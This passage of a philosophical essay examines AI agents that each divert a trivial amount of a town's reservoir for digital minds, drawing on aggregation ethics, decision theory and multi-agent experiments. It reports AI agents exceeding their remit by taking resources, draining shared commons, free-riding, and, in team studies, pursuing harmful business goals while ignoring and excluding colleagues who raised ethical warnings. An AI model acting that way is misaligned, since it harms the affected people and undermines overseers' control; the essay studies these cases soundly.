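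- **Preferences.** If well-being means getting what you want, a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist is very easy to satisfy.
- **Achievement and friendship.** A mind that never tires could pursue harder goals and keep up more close friendships than any human.
- **Size.** If well-being grows faster than cost as minds get bigger, a few giant minds would be most efficient. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would be. It would be a coincidence if the best size were a human's.

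Some of these depend on a particular theory of well-being, but they think at least one is likely to work on most popular theories. This argument is about what is possible, so an agent can't use it to work out how much any existing system gains from 10 litres.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, points out that the paper seems to conflate the claim that one digital mind might gain more than one human could with the claim that many ordinary digital minds might together gain more than a human does. The difference need not matter to a utilitarian, but some of the residents' best defences depend on which claim is true.

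### What would be left for humans?

Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. But under many other moral theories, it is typically admirable but optional to give away your own possessions, and forbidden to redistribute other people's.

Even so, ordinary principles could leave humans with very little. Suppose a government pays a basic income to humans and digital minds alike. If digital minds copy themselves fast enough, an equal payment falls below what a human needs to live. If the government tries to benefit everyone equally instead, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. To avoid this, the government would have to favour humans or limit copying. Shulman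 and Bostrom think a limit could be fair, since societies would surely restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" also proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. This would be almost as good for the super-beneficiaries as having everything. It could also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds might create so much wealth that a tiny share would be plenty.

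The compromise fails in the reservoir case because the amount of water is fixed. A share of 0.01 per cent gives the whole town 10 litres a day, or 1 millilitre for each resident, which is the same amount they have left after 9,999 diversions.

### Kagan's formula when the gain is larger

Kagan's reply to the inefficacy argument seemed to help the residents, since under it an uncertain agent can't treat its diversion as harmless. But his formula gives each act an expected value of (g − B)/n, where g is the total good, B the total harm and n the number of acts. He notes that B is always greater than g in the cases that concern him.

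Call the harm that one resident suffers by losing a day's water one unit. Then all 10,000 diversions do 10,000 units of harm. Suppose that each 10 litres gives digital minds five units of good, so g is 50,000. The expected value of one diversion is

(50,000 − 10,000)/10,000 = 4

and the value of all of them is 40,000. The formula makes the verdict on each act match the verdict on all of them together. When the total is bad, it condemns each act, and when the total is good, it recommends each act. Kagan doesn't discuss this reversal, but he does say that a consequentialist needn't be troubled by cases in which somebody suffers for the greater good.

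The formula compares making all the diversions with making none, so it may not show a better outcome in between. Suppose that 60 per cent of the harm comes from losing the last litre. The last 1,000 diversions then do 6,000 units of harm and only 5,000 of good. If the agents stop after 9,000, each resident keeps a litre and the total value is 41,000 instead of 40,000. An agent with a reliable meter would stop there, but one that knew nothing about the other agents would go ahead because it would expect its own diversion to do four units more good than harm.

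### Ten thousand permissible steps

Anyone who still objects to the diversions has to appeal to a constraint, a moral rule that forbids some acts even when they would do more good than harm. Most constraints give way when enough is at stake, and how a constraint gives way determines whether an operator can evade it by splitting one act into many smaller ones.

Suppose a constraint forbids taking people's water unless the total gain is at least 100 times the total loss. Taking the whole supply is forbidden, since the gain is only five times the loss. Dividing the taking into small diversions doesn't change this ratio, so each diversion is forbidden too.

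Now suppose the constraint forbids only serious losses, so an agent may impose a trivial loss on someone for a large gain. This seems closer to what most people believe. If I need a few drops from your bottle to save someone's life, I may surely take them. The first diversion leaves each resident with 9.999 litres and gives digital minds five units, so it is permissible. Each later diversion takes another millilitre from each resident for another five units, so it is permissible too. After 10,000 diversions the residents have no water, although the same constraint would have forbidden one agent to take it all at once.

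The ratio version avoids this problem, but a hundred units of good could come from a million digital minds each having a slightly nicer afternoon. With enough such minds, the ratio version would permit letting a person die of thirst for their benefit. Many philosophers reject this kind of trade, and the best-known way to rule it out is limited aggregation.

### Adding up only comparable claims

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) introduces the view with two choices. In each, you can save one person from death or a larger number of people from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first choice and a mild headache in the second. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death but that no number of headaches would.

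Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits these judgements. It has five parts, which Tomlin sets out:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to your help.
2. Claims compete if you can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from your help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
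5. You should do whatever satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve later defended the fourth part by appealing to sympathy. He argued that we should count someone's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather avoid paralysis than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would rather avoid a headache than save that life.

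The principle is about whom to help. As Tomlin notes, someone who thinks we should save the many needn't think we may kill one person to do so. So the principle best fits the top-up case, where the agents are deciding where to send their own water. Since the residents own the water in the reservoir, their claims there should probably count for more.

None of these philosophers discusses diversions by AI agents, but their principle gives different answers depending on whether we apply it to one diversion or to all of them. In the table, each diversion does five units of good.

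| Who gains from each diversion | One diversion at a time | All 10,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| One digital mind, a different one each time, which escapes erasure | Divert, since a millilitre is irrelevant next to a life | Divert, since both sides have serious claims and the minds' add up to more |
| 50,000 digital minds, different ones each time, which each gain as much as a resident loses with a millilitre | Divert, since the claims are equally small and the minds have more of them | Leave the water, since each resident has a serious claim and each mind a trivial one |
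| The same single digital mind every time | Divert | Divert, if its claim is so strong that the residents' don't count |

Considering the diversions together protects the residents only when the gain is spread thinly over many digital minds, so it matters how many of them benefit.

The last row is alarming because if a single mind gained a thousand times as much as each resident lost, the residents' claims might be as irrelevant as headaches next to a death. The principle would then require the agents to let 10,000 people go without water, though the residents would lose ten times more in total than the mind gained. Limited aggregation would therefore favour a utility monster even more than utilitarianism does. Voorhoeve's appeal to sympathy suggests a way to avoid this result. If it is easy to sympathise with someone who puts their own survival ahead of a stranger's bliss, however great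 the bliss, then a claim to enough water to live on always counts.

### Do the groups add up?

Tomlin objects that Voorhoeve's fourth part is ambiguous when a group contains both strong and weak claims. We could compare each claim with the strongest claim in the other group, or with the strongest claim anywhere.

Suppose we decide whether a claim counts by comparing it with the strongest claim in the other group. You can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the case for saving the ten is only slightly stronger. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side, and a billion such people to the other side. The one added claim counts because the strongest claim against it is severe impairment. The billion don't count because they compete with death. So the dying person's side can now win, even though the other side gained a billion times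 as many people.

Judging every claim against the strongest claim anywhere leads to a different absurd result. A lifeboat is heading for 100 people facing mild impairment instead of ten facing severe impairment. The crew then learn that someone in the group of 100 is dying. The mild impairments are too minor to count beside a death, but the ten severe impairments still count and together outweigh it, so the crew must go to the ten instead. Similarly, finding a dying patient in the town could be a reason to send the water elsewhere. Tomlin tries two more complicated rules, which also fail, and he fears that no rule can avoid both kinds of problem.

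Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". On some versions, a losing group can overtake the winning group even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winning group does. On the others, two groups that each lose separately can win when they are combined and compared with the two groups that beat them. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* replies that limited aggregation can avoid the first problem, which is devastating, and that the second is not devastating even though it is unavoidable.

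The second problem resembles the reservoir case. Suppose that each 10 litres saves one digital mind from erasure, but that this is worth only half a unit. Each mind's claim still outweighs 10,000 separate losses of a millilitre, but the residents' claims outweigh the minds' when we consider all the diversions together. The result reverses because the same 10,000 residents lose water every time, so each resident's claim grows from a millilitre to a whole day's supply.

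### One diversion or the total?

In a talk on what he called the Triviality Problem, Parfit gave a reason not to apply limited aggregation to single acts. Many people think we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give each of many people an extra minute. Suppose a million helpers each face this choice about the same million people. If each helper gives a different person a year, everyone gets one year. If each helper gives everyone a minute, everyone gets a million minutes, or almost two years. So if the helpers ignore the minutes as trivial, everyone gets about half as much extra life.

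Agents that ignore losses measured in millilitres make the same mistake when each diversion gives digital minds only half as much as humans lose. Each agent thinks it is saving a mind while doing trivial harm, but together they do twice as much harm as good.

But judging each diversion as if all 10,000 agents were diverting is also a mistake. If only one agent ever diverts, and its 10 litres will save a digital mind from erasure, it would be callous to refuse because of what would happen if everyone did it. The decision should depend on how much the residents are actually losing. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, explains how an agent could take those losses into account while still judging its own act.

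McMahan changes Parfit's example so that the victims can just barely feel each shock. He compares the torturers who each give a tiny shock to the same thousand people with a group he calls the Inflictors. Each Inflictor also gives a tiny shock to a thousand people, but no two Inflictors have any victims in common. Each person who presses a button causes the same total pain in both cases. But the Inflictors leave a million people slightly annoyed, and the torturers leave a thousand people in agony. McMahan thinks the Inflictors' acts are much less wrong, even if each has five thousand victims instead of one thousand. He concludes that the wrongness of such an act depends on four things:

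- how much harm it does to each victim;
- how much harm it does in total;
- how great the whole harm is to which it contributes for each victim;
- how culpable the agent is.

By the third factor, an agent that takes a millilitre from people does very little wrong if they are losing nothing else, but something serious if they are losing everything. An operator therefore can't make the diversions innocent by dividing them among more agents.

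Unlike philosophers who think the wrong lies in taking part in a group, McMahan thinks collaboration doesn't matter in itself. He imagines a single torturer who adds a tiny shock to the pain of 999 insect bites, and thinks the torturer acts just as wrongly as if 999 people had caused the rest of the pain. On this view, it would also be wrong to take a millilitre of water from each resident when a drought had already taken nearly everything. This seems wrong, though a defender of collaboration could reply that the residents have an extra complaint against people who planned together to leave them thirsty.

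### May the residents stop the agents by force?

McMahan mainly asks how much harm a defender may do to people like these torturers. He assumes that a defender may kill someone to stop him from single-handedly torturing a victim for eight hours. When each torturer gives only tiny shocks, he thinks the answer depends partly on how many others the defender can stop.

If the defender can stop only one torturer, killing him would be disproportionate, since it would hardly reduce anyone's pain. Even breaking his wrists might be too much. If the only choice is between killing all thousand torturers and killing none, McMahan thinks the defender may kill them all. Otherwise a thousand innocent people will suffer terribly, and the torturers are culpable and could easily have avoided the situation.

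A defender who can kill any number of the torturers would be wrong to kill only ten, which achieves too little, or as many as 950, since the last ones killed would have been adding only to mild pain. McMahan can't say exactly where the limits lie. He also notes that killing one torturer fewer always seems better, because each death makes only a trivial difference to the victims. If we keep subtracting one, we conclude that the defender may kill nobody, which McMahan rejects. So slicing can mislead the defender too, since a defender who considers the torturers one at a time will spare them all.

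McMahan allows one unsettling exception. If a thousand people torture a single victim with tiny shocks, he thinks that killing any number of them would be disproportionate. People who would each have been willing to torture the victim alone can therefore make killing them disproportionate by dividing the work. The exception doesn't apply at the reservoir, because every agent there takes water from all 10,000 residents.

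The residents would normally defend themselves by shutting agents down. If an agent has no interests of its own, pausing it does almost no harm, and the residents may pause it even to recover only a millilitre each. The case is harder if the agents are digital minds and the only way to stop them is to erase them. By McMahan's reasoning, the residents shouldn't erase one agent to recover a millilitre each, but they may erase all 10,000 if the only alternative is losing all their water. If they could choose how many to erase, they should stop once everyone had enough water to live comfortably. If locking the valves would work just as well, they shouldn't erase any, because McMahan thinks nobody can be liable to harm that is morally unnecessary.

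He also thinks a defender may kill one torturer if this would stop 99 others as well, though he would not approve of the killing if it stopped only the shock that torturer gives. An agent that coordinates a hundred others might be in that torturer's position.

But McMahan's torturers act out of malice, without justification or excuse. Agents that do five times as much good as harm may have a justification, and the residents' right to use force against them depends on whether they have one.

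### Should the diversions stand?

The case for letting the diversions stand is stronger than it may seem to humans. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. If the digital minds meet this standard, we can imagine the water going to 50,000 dying refugees instead. The town would be hard to defend if it refused them any water because it had owned the reservoir first. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims of privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

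Even people who believe in constraints usually think we owe some help to others in desperate need. If each resident ought to give up a litre a day to save other lives, the first 1,000 diversions take only what the residents should have given. The agents may have been wrong to take the water without asking, but perhaps they should not return it.

This argument doesn't justify taking all the water. Almost nobody thinks people must die of thirst whenever someone else would gain more from their water, and Quinn's argument about ownership explains why. The refugees' claims would have a limit, but digital minds can copy themselves and so create new claims. If the town gives up its reservoir today, twice as many minds may need another one tomorrow. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say that rapid copying could make claims for support practically unlimited.

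The gain is also uncertain, because the digital minds may have no well-being. If p is the probability that they have any, each diversion does an expected 5p units of good and one unit of harm, so its expected value is positive only if p is more than 20 per cent. The agents that estimate p work for the digital minds, so the residents have good reason to want somebody else to check the estimate. Wrongly diverting water could also be much harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, since the town can send water to the cooling system next year, but nobody can revive residents who have died of thirst.

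It therefore seems reasonable to let some diversions stand, up to a limit that leaves the residents a decent supply, and to reverse the rest. The agents can't find this limit by looking at their own diversions, since the 1,001st takes the same twenty drops from each resident as the first. The residents and the waterworks would have to set it for the reservoir as a whole.

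## Are many copies of one model many agents or one?

So far each of the 10,000 agents has counted as a separate agent, even if they all run the same model. Parfit's torturers are different people who decide separately, so one may quit while the other 999 continue. Copies of one model share weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. If they also get the same instructions and the same readings from the reservoir, whatever leads one copy to divert will probably lead the rest to do so.

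### When 9,950 copies choose alike

In the earlier example of the town with 100 standpipes, the waterworks closes one for every 100 diversions. An operator runs 9,950 copies of one model, and each copy knows that they will all choose alike. If they all divert, 99 standpipes close and 9,900 people get no water. If only one copy refused, the other 9,949 would still divert and 99 standpipes would still close.

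Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a version in 1978, and David Lewis published another in 1981. A copy that follows the theory considers what the other 9,949 copies might do. If they all divert, diverting its own 10 litres closes no extra standpipe. If they all hold back, the small tank replaces its 10 litres. Diverting does no harm in either case and benefits the digital minds, so the copy diverts. Every other copy reasons the same way, so 9,900 people go without water.

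Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent should choose the act that it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. This theory disagrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers you two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed one, because people who do so nearly always get the million.

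A copy at the reservoir is in a similar position. If it diverts, it can infer that the other copies are almost certainly diverting too and that 9,900 people will have no water, whereas if it refuses, it can infer that the town is safe. This correlation matters even if the copies aren't perfectly alike. If diverting raised the probability that all the others divert from 45 per cent to 55 per cent, then under evidential decision theory an expected loss of water for about 990 people would still count against diverting.

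The main objection to evidential decision theory is that an action can be good news without having a good effect. Imagine smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Giving up smoking would be good evidence that you don't have the gene, but it wouldn't remove the gene if you did. Lewis complained that the theory recommends managing the news about things nobody can change. Likewise, one copy's refusal to divert doesn't stop any other copy from diverting.

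Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a way between the two in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results wherever anyone computes that function. Two calculators of the same make both show 56 for seven times eight. Neither causes the other's answer, but if the answer were different, both would show it. On this view, each copy is settling the function's output, which 9,950 valves depend on. Smokers with the gene can still smoke, because the gene doesn't depend on the function's output.

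Critics object that it is unclear which systems compute the same function. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, and asked whether the two run the same algorithm. He thought there was no fact of the matter. The same question arises for a model and a slightly retrained version of it. The theory also has to say what would follow if a function gave an output it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if seven times eight were 57. There is no generally accepted way to answer such questions.

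Under both theories, an agent can't excuse a diversion by saying that it makes no difference, but neither theory includes a constraint that protects the residents. A copy that counts the harm done by all the copies must also count the good they do. If each diversion again gives digital minds five units of good, the copies together do 49,750 units of good and 9,900 units of harm. Both theories then recommend diverting, unless the agent also accepts a constraint.

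Copies that choose alike also don't have to act alike. They could all adopt the rule "divert only if your serial number is 99 or lower". Ninety-nine copies would divert, the tank would cover the shortfall, and no standpipe would close. Copies without serial numbers could each divert with a probability of 1 in 200. About 50 would do so, and the chance of reaching 100 would be negligible. When copies really do choose alike, the answer to "what if everyone did this?" predicts what will happen. For human shoppers the question is hypothetical, and Budolfson's stampede shows how badly it can mislead someone who is the only one to stop.

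### How alike do copies really choose?

Language models usually pick each word at random, in proportion to probabilities the model computes. Two copies with the same prompt therefore share a tendency but can give different answers. If a model diverts 95 per cent of the time, about 9,450 of the 9,950 copies will divert, and one copy's refusal shows only that it was among the other 5 per cent. A copy that knows this figure learns almost nothing about the rest from its own choice, so evidential decision theory gives it little reason to refuse. A copy using functional decision theory can still consider what the 95 per cent should have been.

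Copies can also behave differently because they have different jobs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a consultancy proposal, and drew on cases in which American regulators had penalised companies. The other two were software team projects to build a news recommender and a policy for treating sepsis patients. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the interests of other people.

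With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On 74 proposals, an AI grader gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.42 out of 1 and the single agents 0.85, while human raters gave them 0.38 and 0.72. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. Shen and colleagues report that a team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

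All the members of such a team ran the same model, but they made different choices. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or project revenue carried out their tasks. Some agents ignored colleagues' warnings and left those colleagues out of later emails. So an operator can't infer from one copy's refusal that its whole fleet would refuse, particularly if it has split the task so that no copy sees all of it.

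The ethics gap between teams and single agents varies by model and task. With Opus 4.5, a later model, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no such gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent.

But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from cases in 2025 and 2026 that when one instance goes wrong in a particular situation, other instances are likely to follow. The copies at the reservoir probably fall between the torturers, who choose separately, and the calculators, which can't disagree.

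### Copies that share a resource

The best-known experiment on language models sharing a resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Five copies of a model harvested fish from one lake each month and could talk between harvests. Other versions used a pasture or a polluted river. Most models exhausted the resource. The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which repeats the experiment, gives the prompt's wording, which includes the largest harvest the stock could sustain and a warning that the stock would fall if everyone took more.

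The hint includes the agent's arithmetic as well as a question. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits it from its version of GovSim because the hint gives agents the reasoning they are supposed to produce. The paper's version also omits the conversations. The pool holds 100 units, and after each round the remaining units double, up to that limit. Five agents could take 10 units each indefinitely, but if each took 20, the pool would be empty after one round.

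*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the reservoir case. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) played households with solar power and a shared energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had 7.25 to spare by day, so together they needed 11 from the reserve each round. The prompt told every agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. It didn't ask the agents to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate.

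The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. When it could replace 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours a round, the agents kept it healthy. At 10 kilowatt-hours, all three models drew it down. At 9.17, the reserve stayed on average 39 to 58 per cent below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents' later supply fell. Yet a single policy applied to all four agents would have sustained the reserve.

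The four agents had identical needs and identical models. A copy that expected the other three to do whatever it did would in effect have been choosing one policy for all four, but the copies didn't end up choosing this way. That explains only part of their failure to preserve the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish households would also have preserved it if they had cared enough about their own later supply. The agents behaved like impatient people, and an impatient agent can be just as short-sighted when it chooses for all its copies.

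### What counts as one act?

When Spiekermann compares one short drive with a whole year of driving, he relies on the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's point that small acts can be parts of a larger act. He thinks this point covers many cases of pollution but not the torturers, because each torturer pushes his button once, and that push is not part of any larger act of his.

Grouping by time doesn't help much at the reservoir either. One instance that diverts 10 litres every day for a year takes a total of 365 millilitres from each resident, about a large glass of water. Grouping by copies has a much larger effect. If 9,950 diversions are parts of one act, that act cuts off 9,900 people in a day. Whether we may group them this way depends on whether one agent performed them all.

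Spiekermann also explains that moral theories usually hold everyone else's actions fixed when assessing an act because we want to know what was under the person's control, and other people's choices aren't. Frank Jackson applied this reasoning to two assassins who fire at once, as David and the other shooter did, and held that neither does wrong on consequentialist grounds. But Spiekermann notes that this defence works only if the assassins shoot independently. If someone had programmed both rifles, we wouldn't hold one shot fixed while judging the other.

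There are at least four candidates for the agent that diverts the water.

| Candidate | What it settles | If it had gone the other way | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | A single valve | 99 standpipes still close | It may exist for one task only |
| The model | How copies tend to respond | None close, if copies reliably refuse | It acts only through its instances, and other operators run it too |
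| The operator's fleet | All 9,950 valves | None close | Its members may not act as a unit |
| The developer | How the model is trained and who may use it | None close, if the model refuses such work | It is far from the valves and may not know of the town |

The last two rows lead to people or companies, which makes the moral question much easier. An operator that tells 9,950 copies to supply the cooling system makes one choice. It can foresee the result, and if it chooses otherwise, 9,900 people keep their water. We can say that it harms them without a theory of tiny contributions, just as we could for a man who waters his garden through a hose with 9,950 holes. Because the operator sends fifty agents more than a multiple of 100, each copy has the excuse that its own diversion made no difference, but the operator does not have that excuse.

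A developer is in a similar position if it can foresee that its model will take people's water when an operator asks. It has much less excuse for not knowing how the copies will behave, because it can test one copy thousands of times before release. But it may not know who will run the copies or near which town.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the policy "the natural unit of human oversight" because AI assistants decide too quickly and too often for people to approve each action. An instance that could recognise what the operator was doing may still have done wrong by joining in. But looking at the policy means that excusing every instance wouldn't remove responsibility for the drought.

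### When the agents come from many companies

Now suppose 100 companies each run 100 agents at the standpipes. Removing 100 diversions from any total reduces the number of closures by exactly one, so each company decides whether 100 people have water. The single-choice argument therefore applies to each company.

Treating a company's copies as one agent doesn't remove the excuse when companies are smaller. If 199 companies run 50 agents each, there are 9,950 diversions. If one company pulls out, 9,900 remain, and 99 standpipes close either way. Each company can then truthfully say that its own diversions made no difference, as each instance could before. A company that doesn't know the total can't say this, because by Kagan's reasoning there is an even chance that its 50 diversions decide whether 100 people have water.

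The float switch, which cuts off the whole town after 6,000 diversions, is an even stricter case. If 10,000 agents would otherwise divert, a company can prevent the cutoff alone only if it controls more than 4,000 of them. Suppose three developers supply the models for 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 of the agents, and each can make its own copies refuse. The largest can prevent the cutoff alone, and the other two can do so only together. So whether a single choice explains the harm depends on how concentrated the market is. If all the agents come from one developer, the town has at least one clear party to complain to.

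Company boards also choose separately, like Parfit's torturers, so reasoning about copies gives them no extra reason to hold back. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) mathematically models separate populations that share one resource, each with its own decision-maker. In this model, the state of the resource gets worse as the number of populations grows, although it doesn't always run out.

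Willis and colleagues found something similar when they simulated 512 users choosing AI assistants. Three language models had each written hundreds of strategies for sharing a resource, some under instructions to be selfish and others under instructions to benefit the group. The users played in groups and tended to copy the setups that earned more. On a scale from the worst possible welfare to the best, groups of 4 ended up at 91 per cent and groups of 64 at 15 per cent. The game had only two options, and each strategy stayed fixed while a game lasted, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a real market. They do suggest that looking at policies isn't a complete solution, because when thousands of users each choose a policy, each choice can have as little effect as one valve.

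### Many hands and group agents

Political theorists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an organisation's actions that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect the same difficulty in large systems of AI agents and warn that central oversight may not be possible.

At the reservoir, a log can record every use of a valve, so the agents that diverted water can be identified, but each can show that its own diversion made no difference. In other cases, it may also be hard to tell who is responsible. For example, one company trains a model, a second writes its instructions, a third rents it the computers, and the waterworks gives it access to the valves without asking how many copies there are. Each could reasonably have expected one of the others to check the number of copies.

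One response is to treat the agents as a single group agent. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that groups of AI agents could act as coherent units, as companies do, and might have goals that none of their members has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) suggest in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal.

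Their example is a common design for learning programs, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor favours actions with high predicted reward, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves like one agent that does. They also require that the agent's behaviour change with its circumstances, because otherwise we could call a stone an agent that is content with whatever happens.

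By this test, being alike doesn't make 9,950 copies one agent. Suppose the cooling system suddenly needs only half the water. If the fleet's total also falls by half, because some copies close their valves while others carry on, then treating the fleet as one agent that supplies the cooling system predicts its behaviour well. If every copy keeps diverting 10 litres, the copies are only many similar agents. Jørgensen and colleagues note that copies may need a different idea of rationality from the usual one, in which each agent makes its best reply to what the others do. They show that a group can sometimes count as one agent under another idea of rationality when it doesn't under the usual one.

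Calling the fleet an agent is useful in practice even if nobody settles whether it has a mind. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare ownerless AI agents to ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if its owner is abroad and never appears, and nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's money or stop its software. Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind agents that keep running, pay their own server costs and have no owner anyone can find.

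The proposal wouldn't work on single instances, since the operator could start another copy before the court had finished with the first. It might work on the fleet's bank account or its access to the valves. But it would also give operators a new way to escape liability, because they could put all their agents in a fleet with no money and let the town sue the fleet. The proposal makes sense as an addition to the operator's liability but would be dangerous as a replacement.

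### Who should pay?

Proposals about who should pay differ in how much a victim must prove. In the United States, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when one harms them. The European Union has already extended its product liability rules to software, and the revised rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, if several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

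Under these rules, the residents would not have to identify which instance was responsible. But product liability covers defects, and a model that did exactly what its operator asked may not have one. If the operator's instructions caused the drought, ordinary liability for the operator's own conduct seems a better fit. The town would then have to show either that the operator ran enough of the agents to matter, or that the court should consider all the operators together, as the judges did with the forty tanneries.

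Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some systems leave no acceptable way to assign responsibility to individual people or agents. They set four conditions for an acceptable assignment: nobody bears responsibility without having contributed, nobody bears more than they could foresee, someone bears more than a trivial share for every kind of outcome, and the shares add up to the whole. They argue that these conditions conflict once the AI agents are autonomous enough and humans and agents influence each other in a loop. They propose holding groups accountable instead, and cite the legal rule that each of several defendants can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

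The proof depends on a particular mathematical model, and the 3,000 computer-generated examples can confirm only that the mathematics works. The proof also doesn't clearly apply to the reservoir, where an operator can send out its fleet and take no further part. Still, the same tension exists in the town. If 10,000 operators run one agent each, each operator's fair share of the cost is tiny, and making one of them pay for the whole drought is harsh unless it can recover most of the money from the others.

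### Why limits per agent fail

AI crawlers already show how small takings add up. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, often to collect training data for AI models. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, published in April 2025 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. Automated programs caused most of the growth. Bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Crawlers cost more to serve because they also request obscure pages, which have to come from the Foundation's central servers. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which the Foundation stores close to them.

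This used up spare capacity that readers sometimes needed. When the former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people went to Wikipedia to watch a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of the Foundation's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour. No single request from a crawler caused that, and most would have done no harm on an ordinary day. Smaller sites have had worse problems. Willis and colleagues mention code-hosting sites that went down because competing crawlers accidentally overloaded them.

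The crawlers show how limits on individual takers can fail, although they aren't digital minds and, because Wikipedia invites people to reuse its content, they aren't stealing from readers as the agents steal from the residents. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, complained that crawlers were reaching it from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Each address made no more than one request in any period he measured, so a limit of one request per address would have stopped none of them.

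A per-agent limit on the reservoir has the same weakness. If the town can spare 10,000 litres a day, a daily limit of 1 litre per agent protects it from 10,000 agents, but an operator can take the whole 100,000-litre supply by running 100,000. Rationing water per person avoids this problem because people can't copy themselves, whereas an operator can run another copy of an agent for almost nothing. Limits per company are better because founding a company takes more effort, though an operator could still use several companies.

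A limit on the total doesn't depend on counting agents. If the pipe to the cooling system closes after 10,000 litres, the residents keep 9 litres each however many agents there are and whoever owns them. The limit doesn't determine which agents get the 10,000 litres, and the fastest may take them all. That is a dispute among the digital minds and their operators, and some of them can lose out without the residents getting less water.

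Such a limit has to apply to everything that draws on the resource, and the body that sets it must be able to tell diversions from ordinary use. This is easy when the diversion runs through a separate pipe, but harder on a website, where a crawler can look like a human reader. A draft of Wikimedia's plan for 2025–26 set a target for scrapers' total traffic, aiming to cut their requests by 20 per cent and their bandwidth by 30 per cent. If a town limits diversions from its own reservoir, agents may also start drawing from the next town's.

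*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which respect a shared resource soon lose out to agents that don't, so the shared system has to enforce the limit. Leaving agents to police one another looks unpromising. In an earlier experiment described in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents could pay to punish free-riders, but models built for reasoning avoided punishing and free-rode more themselves.

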